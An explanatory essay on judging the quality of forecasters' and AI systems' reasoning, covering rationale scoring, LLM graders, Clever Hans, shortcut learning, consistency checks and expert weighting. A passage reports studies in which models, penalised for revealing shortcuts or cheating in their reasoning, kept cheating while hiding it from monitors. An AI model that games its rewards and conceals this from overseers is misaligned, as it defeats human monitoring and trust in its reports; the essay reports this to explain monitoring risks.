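In the Good Judgment tournament, the use of comparison classes in forecasters' written reasons had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy, and weighing opposing views had a correlation of 0.28. Among 485 paid online workers in a later tournament, the figures were 0.18 and 0.20. In one season, forecasters also ticked a box when they thought they had used a comparison class. These reports correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the program's scores of their written reasons.

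Some of the word counts were linked to accuracy in one group but not in another. Tentative words such as "perhaps" correlated with accuracy on Good Judgment Open and among the online workers, but hardly at all in the Good Judgment tournament (0.03). Tentative wording may therefore be only a superficial sign of good judgment, and anyone could learn to use it without forecasting any better.

### Sixty patterns of reasoning

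A program that counts words can detect the word "average" but not whether the writer is using the average sensibly. Language models can do better because they respond to the meaning of a passage. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues published the largest test of this so far, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, in June 2026. They described sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected forecasters who reduced a complicated situation to a single cause to be less accurate.

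The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each rationale with its question and forecast, and the model scored every pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. They then used a statistical method to find the weights that best predicted accuracy, and tested the weighted score on forecasts they had held back. They registered the main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a comparison after seeing which ones worked.

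The rationales came from the Good Judgment tournament, which collected 424,764 of them. About 175,000 were copies of ten stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers kept the first rationale that each forecaster gave on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words. The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the preceding forecasts, usually eleven. They measured accuracy over a season only for forecasters who had written rationales on at least ten questions.

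| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 55,463 | 1,770 |
| Correlation of the new score with accuracy | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of older text measures with accuracy | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Variation in accuracy that the new score explains | 4% | 26% |
| Variation in accuracy that older measures explain | 0.4% | 15% |

The last two rows are the squares of the correlations. Rationales explain little of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts because most of it comes from how events happen to turn out. Averaging over a season removes much of this luck but not all of it, so rationales probably explain somewhat more than 26% of the variation in skill itself. If luck accounted for a quarter of the variation in seasonal accuracy, for example, rationales would explain about 35% of the rest, which still leaves most of the differences between forecasters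 unexplained.

Forecasters who did well tended to cite facts, pay attention to timing, and give probabilities that fitted their reasons. Those who did badly tended to oversimplify, rely on gut feeling, or look only for evidence on one side. At the forecaster level, 36 patterns were clearly linked to accuracy, 34 of them in the direction the researchers had predicted.

GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of these questions, which date from 2011 to 2015. The model could then have shown the same outcome bias as Baron and Hershey's students. To check, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales about events in the summer of 2025, well after the model's training cutoff. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so exposure to the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

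But the score may reflect things other than reasoning. Agreement with teammates was one of the patterns with the largest positive weights for forecasters. Forecasters in teams were more accurate anyway, so the score may partly identify people who had good colleagues to copy. GPT-4o's input also included the probability. If it rated reasons lower when the probability was implausible, the score would partly measure the forecast.

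The score identifies weak forecasters better than excellent ones. When the researchers sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by this score, the lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and by 0.02 within the top three. A manager could use the score to decide which forecasts to ignore, but it would be little help in choosing between two competent ones.

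Where a track record exists, it is still a better guide to a person's skill than their written reasons. In a test on 990 forecasters across successive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next, while the rationale score correlated at 0.55. (The 0.70 is well above Atanasov and Himmelstein's figures, at least partly because this measure of accuracy also depends on how many questions a person answered, which may be a stable habit.) For single forecasts, the rationale score was a slightly better predictor than past accuracy, at 0.16 against 0.13. The rationale score is also available before any question resolves, and scoring all 55,463 rationales cost only about $400.

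### What human readers reward

In the tournament's final season, forecasters rated others' rationales from 1 to 5. Across 5,190 of these rationales, the average human rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the language model's score. Length had almost no connection with accuracy in this sample, but it had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings (using the square root of the word count). Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a bad forecast after controlling for the other patterns, but it made almost no difference to the ratings.

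The human raters were at a disadvantage because they saw only the reasons, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast and could check whether the reasons fitted it, which was one of the most useful patterns. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each of 141 forecasters, the gap was much smaller (0.40 against 0.50) and not statistically significant. On the 2025 questions, human ratings of single forecasts were slightly better than the model's score (0.19 against 0.16), although length again strongly influenced them.

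Human readers therefore have some ability to recognise good reasoning, but a forecaster can raise their marks by writing more. Readers also agree only modestly with each other. When two raters had read at least a hundred of the same rationales, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.33, so a forecaster's mark on any one rationale would depend heavily on who read it.

### AI judges of AI reasoning

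AI systems can produce rationales faster than people can read them, so researchers also use language models to grade other models' rationales. Yang and colleagues do this in Prophet Arena, a live test with questions from Kalshi. Each system gives probabilities and a short rationale, but only the probabilities count toward its score. In a separate analysis, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded fuller explanations on five criteria, each from 1 to 5.

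1. Whether the system chose relevant and reliable sources.
2. Whether it extracted the important evidence from them.
3. Whether it combined and weighed the evidence sensibly.
4. Whether its probabilities followed from its reasoning.
5. Whether it recognised uncertainty and counterarguments.

OpenAI's GPT-5 got the highest average mark of the 11 systems, 3.88, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout got the lowest, 2.68. The largest gap between them was in combining the evidence, at 4.14 against 2.29. GPT-5 also forecast more accurately than Llama 4 Scout. But among systems with similar marks, the one with the higher mark did not always forecast better. Gemini 2.5 Flash got a higher average mark than Grok 4 (3.57 against 3.48) but had a slightly worse Brier score (0.197 against 0.189).

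To check the judge, people graded 170 of the explanations without seeing its marks or the systems' names. Their marks differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and on each of the five criteria more than 94% were within one point. Agreement within one point is limited evidence of the judge's accuracy, because most systems averaged between 3 and 4. If nearly all the human marks were 2, 3 or 4, a judge that always gave a 3 would almost always be within one point.

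Even perfect agreement with human graders would show only that the AI judge grades as people do, and people overvalue length. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also graded itself, but it ranked itself eighth of 11 systems, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Yang and colleagues also compared forecasts made with and without a prompt for structured reasoning. The prompt did not significantly change any system's Brier score. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning served mainly as a summary. If so, a developer could make a system's reasoning look better without improving its judgment.

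### Why mathematics is easier to check

In mathematics, a reader can check each step of an argument without waiting for an outcome, so they can catch an answer that is right for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model has to find the largest number C for which a² + b² + c² is at least C(ab + bc + ca) for all positive a, b and c. It sets all three to 1, finds that C can't be more than 1, and answers 1. That is correct, but the model has not shown that the inequality holds with C = 1 for any other values of a, b and c.

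*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on competition-level problems and found many correct answers that rested on unsound steps. Requiring every step to be sound, as well as the final answer to be correct, lowered the share of problems that a model got right by as much as 65.5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, got less than 10% right by this standard.

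AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system produced complete solutions to five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The competition's coordinators graded them by the same criteria as students' solutions and gave them 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The coordinators could check each proof, so they did not need to know how often the system had been right before.

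Forecasting has no equivalent of this check. An analyst might write that three of the last ten similar governments fell within a year and that this one has a smaller majority, so its chance of falling within a year is 40%. A reader can check the count and the majority, and might object that the ten governments were not similar. But no rule leads from these facts to 40% instead of 35% or 50%. To judge whether the analyst weighs such facts well, the reader has to look at the track record.

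### Reasons written for the reader

A rationale may also have little to do with how the forecaster reached the number. Someone could copy a price of 40% from a prediction market and then look for arguments to support it. Every fact in the rationale might be true, and neither a human reader nor a language model could tell that the number came first. Karvetski and colleagues list such after-the-fact reasons as a limitation of their method. The next section describes experiments that edit a model's reasoning to see whether its answer depends on it.

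The data come from people who did not know that a language model would later grade their written reasons on sixty patterns. If a company paid bonuses based on this score, its forecasters would soon adapt, as strategic forecasters do with a known test, by mentioning past cases and trying not to sound certain. The link between the score and accuracy would then probably weaken.

Training can put the same pressure on an AI system. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of completing a task other than as intended, accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone monitoring the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning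 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI researchers had seen something similar on coding tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

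These results suggest a risk for developers who want forecasting systems that don't copy market prices. If they penalise every rationale that mentions a price, a system may learn to keep using prices without mentioning them.

Grading rationales can also be unfair to good forecasters who explain themselves badly. An experienced diplomat may sense from the tone of a statement that talks are about to collapse, without being able to say what in the tone suggested it. A grader would mark down the diplomat's rationale as gut feeling. That would be right on average, since gut feeling was associated with lower accuracy in the tournament, but wrong in this case. The study can't show how common such forecasters are, because it left out rationales of fewer than ten words and so excluded anyone who never explained a forecast.

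### What rationales are good for

Rationales can be useful even if they don't predict who will be accurate. Chang and colleagues found that other forecasters can learn from them. They also help a client decide when to stop relying on a forecast. For example, if an analyst gives a government an 80% chance of surviving and explains that a small party has promised its support, the client knows to reconsider if that party withdraws, which they couldn't have learned from the probability alone.

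A candid rationale can also show where a forecaster's skill is likely to end. The AI system that mentioned relying on market-based trackers in the Financial Times test gave readers reason to think it might struggle on a question without a market. Readers can learn this only if systems disclose what they rely on, which is another reason not to penalise them for doing so.

Some reasons are predictions and can be scored like any others. An analyst who expects a government to fall because parliament will reject its budget can also give a probability for the rejection. If the budget passes and a bribery scandal then brings down the government, the analyst scores well on the government's fall and badly on the budget vote. One such miss could be bad luck, but an analyst who keeps getting the outcome right and the cause wrong probably understands less than the score for outcomes suggests.

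## Changing the inputs to see whether a judgment holds

Researchers can test a judgment by changing the information behind it instead of relying on the forecaster's written reasons. If a success depends on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, it should disappear once the two no longer occur together.

### Clever Hans

In 1904 a Berlin mathematics teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was exhibiting a horse called Clever Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether the horse could work alone, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. He held up numbered cards, sometimes hiding the number from every person present. Hans tapped correctly in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the answer, and in 8% of the 49 where nobody did.

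In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 out of 31. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness could not explain the difference. More ordinary trials, in which the questioner knew the answer, would only have confirmed that Hans was nearly always right.

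Hans was watching the questioner. Without realizing it, people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started his tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number, which stopped it. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner and 6% if he couldn't.

Earlier testers had also tried blinders but reached the wrong conclusion because Hans could peer round them. Pfungst's own trials with small blinders show how this could happen. In 25 trials Hans could not see the questioner, and he got 24% right. In another 39 Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% right. Someone who assumed that the blinders had worked in all 64 trials would have put Hans's success at about 53% and concluded that he didn't need to see anyone.

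### Building cases where the shortcut fails

To test an AI system in the same way, researchers collect cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for language models that judge whether one sentence implies another. A model could correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. But the same assumption gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge". In the models' training data, the shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of the examples it applied to and the wrong answer for 261, so it was right 89% of the time.

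The researchers' test, called HANS, has 30,000 examples, half of which fit one of three related shortcuts and half of which contradict it. All four models they tried did well on an ordinary test. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the shortcut worked, but usually scored below 10% when it failed, where guessing would score 50%. BERT, a leading model at the time, got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". An average over all the examples would have hidden this, because a model that is always right on one half and always wrong on the other scores the same as a guesser.

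Adding similar examples to the training data made the problem less severe, which suggests that the data were part of the cause. A good score on HANS is also less impressive in a model trained that way, because the model may have learned only to handle sentences like those in the test.

Testers can also test a system in a new setting without knowing which cue it uses. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays did well on new images from the same sources, but their predictive performance fell by half on images from another hospital system. They probably relied partly on marks of where an image came from, since signs of disease should carry over between hospitals. This evidence is less precise than the results from HANS, because many things differ between hospitals and the drop doesn't show which of them mattered.

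Similar tests can check whether a system uses information that it should. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimeOmni-o1*, built a system that forecasts series such as electricity demand from past figures and a short text about coming events. When they replaced the text with one from another case, or with an uninformative placeholder, the forecasts got worse. In one example, solar output in part of Germany had peaked at roughly 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts on three consecutive days, and the weather report for the fourth mentioned clouds and showers. The system forecast a peak of 1,144 megawatts, close to the actual 1,090. It forecast 2,414 with the placeholder and 1,758 with another day's weather.

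### Contradictions between forecasts

These tests require the right answers, which may not be known for years when the question is a forecast. Consistency checks don't need outcomes, because they test whether the answers to related questions contradict each other.

Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to event A, 50% to event B and 20% to "A or B" (at least one of them happens). These probabilities can't all be right, since "A or B" happens whenever A does. A bettor who treats her probabilities as prices can profit without knowing anything about either event. He sells her a contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if A happens, and buys one from her for 20 cents that pays $1 if A or B happens. The table shows what she gains or loses.

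| | A happens | Only B happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the contract on A | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Selling the contract on "A or B" | −$0.80 | −$0.80 | +$0.20 |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$1.40 | −$0.40 |

She loses at least 40 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The same trade using B would cost her at least 30 cents. If she keeps her forecasts for A and B, she must give "A or B" at least 60% to avoid a guaranteed loss.

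The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a forecaster if, and only if, her probabilities obey the laws of probability. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this to score AI systems by their largest guaranteed loss per contract,

L = max over b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(Xᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, Xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is the number of contracts the bettor buys (negative if he sells). In the example, he does best by buying half a contract on "A or B" and selling half a contract on A, so L is 20 cents. A score of zero means no further check of the same answers could find a contradiction.

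Andrews stresses that consistent answers can still be bad. Someone who gives a 90% chance to an event that really has a 10% chance, and 10% to its opposite, is consistent.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten consistency rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In more than half of cases, OpenAI's o1-mini broke this rule at least as badly as someone who gives 50% to one and 60% to the other. The researchers then compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score, using two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency. A higher correlation in the table means inconsistency was a better sign of inaccuracy.

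| Rule | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| All ten rules combined | 0.49 to 0.85 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| An event and its opposite | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| "A or B" | −0.31 to 0.24 |

Under the conditional rule, if there is a 50% chance of an election this year and a 40% chance that the government wins if one is held, then the chance that an election is held and the government wins must be 20%. Violations of this rule predicted accuracy well, while violations of the "A or B" rule barely predicted it at all.

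Stronger models are better at both tasks, which probably explains some of the correlation. Errors on a general knowledge test also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55. With ten rules and a limited range of models, a few of the correlations may be high by chance.

Making a forecaster consistent doesn't reliably make it accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts did better on the consistency rules the adjustment targeted, but they did not reliably do better on other rules or become more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question. Training for accuracy may be a better route to consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions also reduced its contradictions, although they had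 not trained it to be consistent.

Contradictions persist in more recent systems. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and could search the news. They took 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and had another model write related ones. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the average squared gap between the forecaster's total and 100% was 0.047, which corresponds to about 22 percentage points. Yang and colleagues, however, found that most systems in Prophet Arena did very well on two simple checks. The GPT-5.1 forecaster answered each question separately, which makes contradictions harder to avoid.

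Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair the forecasts. A language model without special training removed every measured contradiction when asked to reconcile them, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the probabilities to a nearby consistent set also removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8%. The best method, training a model to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions together, removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so the reasoning contained useful information that the probabilities did not.

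### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster's probabilities should also be consistent with each other over time. If she says 60% today but already expects to say 70% after more thought, she should say 70% now. So her starting belief should not predict which way she will change her mind. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The Martingale Score, which He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, introduced for language models, measures departures from this rule. It is the number β₁ in the regression

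later belief − earlier belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the earlier belief doesn't predict. A positive score means that higher starting beliefs tend to be followed by larger upward changes. With a score of 0.05, for example, the average change from a starting belief of 80% is three percentage points higher than the average change from 20%.

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, debatable opinions and decisions about academic papers. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated what they believed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. The average on forecasting questions was 0.037 per step. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates probably don't explain the positive scores, because errors in estimating the earlier belief would push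 the score down. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, no score differed significantly from zero, but those estimates were much noisier.

The researchers call this pattern entrenchment, meaning that reasoning makes the models more confident in what they already believed. But forecasters who start out too cautious can also get a positive score. Suppose an analyst first gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time and 40% to events that happen 20% of the time. After reading more, she moves to 80% and 20%. Her Martingale Score is 2, which is very high, even though her forecasts have improved.

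On forecasting questions, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, which makes entrenchment more plausible for these models. The study found no such link for academic papers. A forecaster who never changes her mind scores exactly zero, so the score fails to detect complete stubbornness.

### Editing the reasons behind a forecast

Experimenters can also edit the written reasons behind a forecast to test whether they affect it. TimeOmni-o1 is well suited to this because it has two parts. A language model writes its reasoning and ends with an instruction, such as that the peak will stay well below the usual highs. A second model then forecasts from the language model's output and the past figures.

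In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment in which they changed only the sentence about the height of the peak. Its five versions ranged from "only a small fraction" of the typical high level to "well above" the typical highs. The highest version produced a higher forecast peak than the lowest in 97.0% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all five versions, the rank correlation between the statements and the forecasts averaged 0.74.

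The edited sentence came from instructions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written for the dataset after seeing what happened, not from TimeOmni-o1's own reasoning. So the experiment shows that the second model follows the instructions it receives, which is slightly different from showing that the system's own reasoning determines its forecasts.

A forecast that moves when its inputs change may still rest on bad reasoning. Most of the five statements must be false in any given case, yet the forecasts usually moved with them. A good forecaster would doubt a statement that solar output will be well above its usual highs on a rainy day. Pfungst could make Hans tap out any answer by moving his own head at the right moment, which proved that the movement controlled the tapping but was no evidence that Hans could do arithmetic.

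If changing the sentence had left the forecasts the same, that would have shown that the sentence was not among the reasons for them. To learn whether a system uses its reasons well, testers have to compare its forecasts with what happened, as Zhang and colleagues did when they swapped the weather reports.

### Finding the cue and deciding whether it matters

McCoy and colleagues could build HANS because they had already thought of the word-overlap shortcut, but other cues are harder to guess. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, researchers tried to remove misleading cues from X-rays before training models to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. They avoided large age differences between the two groups of patients, left out images taken from low-resolution documents, and cropped the images to the lungs. The models still learned something specific to the source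 of the images. The researchers could only suggest possibilities, such as patients' posture or the signature of a machine used only for a COVID-19 ward.

Pfungst first hid the answers from everyone, which removed any cue a person could give, so he didn't have to guess what the cue was. Keeping the answers hidden was hard. When Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right, it turned out that his keeper had been present and knew those answers. Live evaluation of forecasters similarly rules out leaked outcomes without anyone having to find the leak.

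A cue that fails in a test may still be reliable in practice. If one X-ray machine serves only the COVID-19 ward, a model that recognises its images will keep classifying those patients correctly as long as that arrangement lasts. But the doctors who sent the patients there already suspected the disease, so they learn little from the model. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans answered correctly only when the questioner already knew the answer.

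The word-overlap shortcut could be more useful, because it doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. A company that sorts routine documents might accept a model that relies on the shortcut if the documents resemble the training data and an error in about one in nine of the affected cases does little harm. The same model would be a poor choice for reading contracts, where it matters who has to pay whom.

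## What a certificate of AI judgment could claim

The same model can be safe for sorting routine documents and unsafe for reading contracts, so a tester can't declare its judgment good in general. A useful certificate would describe what the system did under test and how far a user can expect similar results outside the test.

### What it would have to state

A language model's name does not identify a forecasting system, because most AI forecasters add a scaffold, a program that takes the model through rounds of research with set prompts and tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying model. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an agent collected evidence from the web, and a language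 model then turned the evidence into a probability. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.134 using evidence that GPT-5 had gathered, so the score reflects both models. On a smaller set of questions, splitting each one into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 without any change of model.

The tester also has to describe the questions and how far ahead the forecasts reached. AI agents wrote the 1,499 questions in this test from news articles and company forecasts. The evidence dated from late October 2025, and every question was due to resolve by the end of December, so the results cover forecasts up to about ten weeks ahead. More than a fifth of the questions concerned regulation and policy, while only 29 concerned elections. A client would therefore learn little from the score about how well the AI can forecast an election in 2028.

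The answers used to score forecasts can also be wrong. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to decide them, and a human expert who checked 100 of the agents' decisions found two wrong yes-or-no answers and two questions that should have been cancelled. A forecaster who gives 95% to what happened has a squared error of 0.0025, or 0.9025 if the tester records the opposite. Two such mistakes in a hundred add 0.018 to the Brier score, nearly twice Dora's expected lead over Emil. They distort a comparison less, since the same wrong answers usually worsen both forecasters' scores.

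Finally, a certificate needs a named baseline, the size of the system's advantage over it with a range that allows for luck, and an expiry date. An advantage can disappear even if the system stays the same. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because the AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems had begun to compete with it. A certificate based on those profits would already have been out of date.

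### New versions and many copies

An update weakens a track record because a different system made the old forecasts. Suppose version 1 beat its baseline by 0.020, with a standard error of 0.005, and past updates have typically moved the lead by 0.010 in either direction. If nobody has tested version 2, the standard error for its lead is

√(0.005² + 0.010²) ≈ 0.011,

more than twice as large as before. Adding thousands of old questions would never bring it below 0.010. New versions are usually better on average, but the client may need the one kind of question on which this one is worse. The cheapest remedy is to give both versions the same fresh questions and check whether the lead has changed.

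Success also brings a system more users, who will then share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 lenders each have their own way of judging loans, and each method has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that ruins the lender. About ten lenders will fail, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 0.2%. Now suppose they all buy the same system, which also has a 1% chance of such a flaw. The expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. That would do much more than a hundred times the harm of ten failures, because no lenders would be left to take over the customers.

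An average score can't reveal this danger, because it counts errors without showing whether lenders make them at the same time. The same evidence might therefore justify certifying a system for one lender but not for a whole banking industry. A good year at all 1,000 lenders also wouldn't count as 1,000 independent tests.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Engineers and scientists have long faced a similar problem with human experts, because they need estimates of things nobody can check in time, such as how much an ice sheet will shrink. In Roger Cooke's classical model, which he published in 1991, experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. Experts who do well then get more weight on the questions that matter.

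Each expert gives a low, middle and high estimate for every quantity, meaning that the true value should fall below the low estimate 5% of the time, below the middle one 50% of the time and below the high one 95% of the time. The three estimates create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If sᵢ is the share of true values that landed in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have, the expert's statistic over N questions is

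2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the p-value of this statistic, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

Suppose Nadia answers ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in her four intervals. Her statistic is 0.89 and her p-value is 0.83. For Piet, the counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so his ranges contain only six of the ten true values. His statistic is 6.2 and his p-value is 0.10. Cooke weights each expert by multiplying the p-value by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. If Nadia and Piet are equally informative, Nadia gets about eight times Piet's weight. If Piet is twice as informative, she gets about four times his weight. Experts whose p-values fall below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score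 on the seed questions.

*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes the best evidence for the method, a study by Eggstaff and colleagues. For each of 62 groups of experts, they calculated weights from some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 45 of the 62 groups, and its combined score was about 2.5 times as high on average. That does not mean its estimates were 2.5 times as accurate, since a difference of only two answers made Nadia's score eight times Piet's. But the middle estimates from performance weighting were also closer to the truth.

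Critics got weaker results. In 2008 Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 groups, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 40 groups and found no significant difference.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to his method. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second. The forecast for heads then rises to 68%, which leaves 32% for the tail that occurred. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the method does worse than a flat 50% forecast every time. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show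 how well the method works in practice. The tests that hold back several questions are better evidence of that, even if the method's inventor reported them.

Those tests also include a failure in a study of fistula, a medical condition, where all eight experts scored poorly. When Cooke based performance weights on one or two seed questions, they beat equal weights in only 38% of the trials. An expert could get nearly all the weight after one lucky answer and then do badly on the rest. Even with ten questions, a common number, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time has a 14% chance of getting a better calibration score than a perfectly calibrated expert.

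The greatest weakness of this evidence for an AI certificate is that the held-back questions were also seed questions. In most of these studies, nobody learned the answers to the questions that mattered in time to use them for validation. The results show that performance on some seed questions carries over to others. Whether it carries over to a question about an ice sheet in 2100 depends on how well the organisers chose the seed questions, and they have to judge that without a score.

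### Questions that resolve late or never

AI forecasters now do well on ordinary questions, nearly matching superforecasters on ForecastBench. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that researchers should next find out how their performance declines as questions become less ordinary.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

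Such tests need many questions, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, Dora would need about 3,900 questions instead of 784 to show her lead over Emil.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a client what to do. Alexander gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the economy would be worse in 2027 if the Democrats won in 2026. The correct answer might be yes, because a bad economy would help the Democrats win and might then continue. A voter would be wrong to conclude from this that electing Democrats damages the economy. The voter needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen after each result with everything else held the same.

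One way to approximate this is to ask for separate forecasts under many combinations of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. According to Alexander, at least one company does something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. History happens only once, so there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

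The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it. Suppose an AI system predicts that building a harbour raises a player's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The researchers could replay the game 10,000 times with the harbour and 10,000 times without it. If the player wins 30% of the first set and 24% of the second, the true effect is about six points, give or take just over one.

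Alexander concedes that forecasting the real world is harder than forecasting a game. He hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in both. It may not be, because a game has fixed rules that a model can read, while an economist may not know which background conditions matter. A good result would justify a claim about causal forecasts in Freeciv and some optimism about other settings.

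When outcomes aren't known, people tend to compare forecasters with one another. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement suggests that none of them made a careless mistake, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because all three may rely on the same published research and assumptions.

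Astral Codex Ten's article also describes asking the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause the writer's own movement supports. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, but admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged him. He may be right, since there is little data on unusual, long-range questions, but anyone can say this about an unwelcome forecast. If a certificate had stated the range of questions it covered, he would have known whether the treaty fell within it before he saw the forecasts.

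### Forecasts of AI progress

Good general forecasters have a poor record on AI progress. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He cites, for example, their forecast in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

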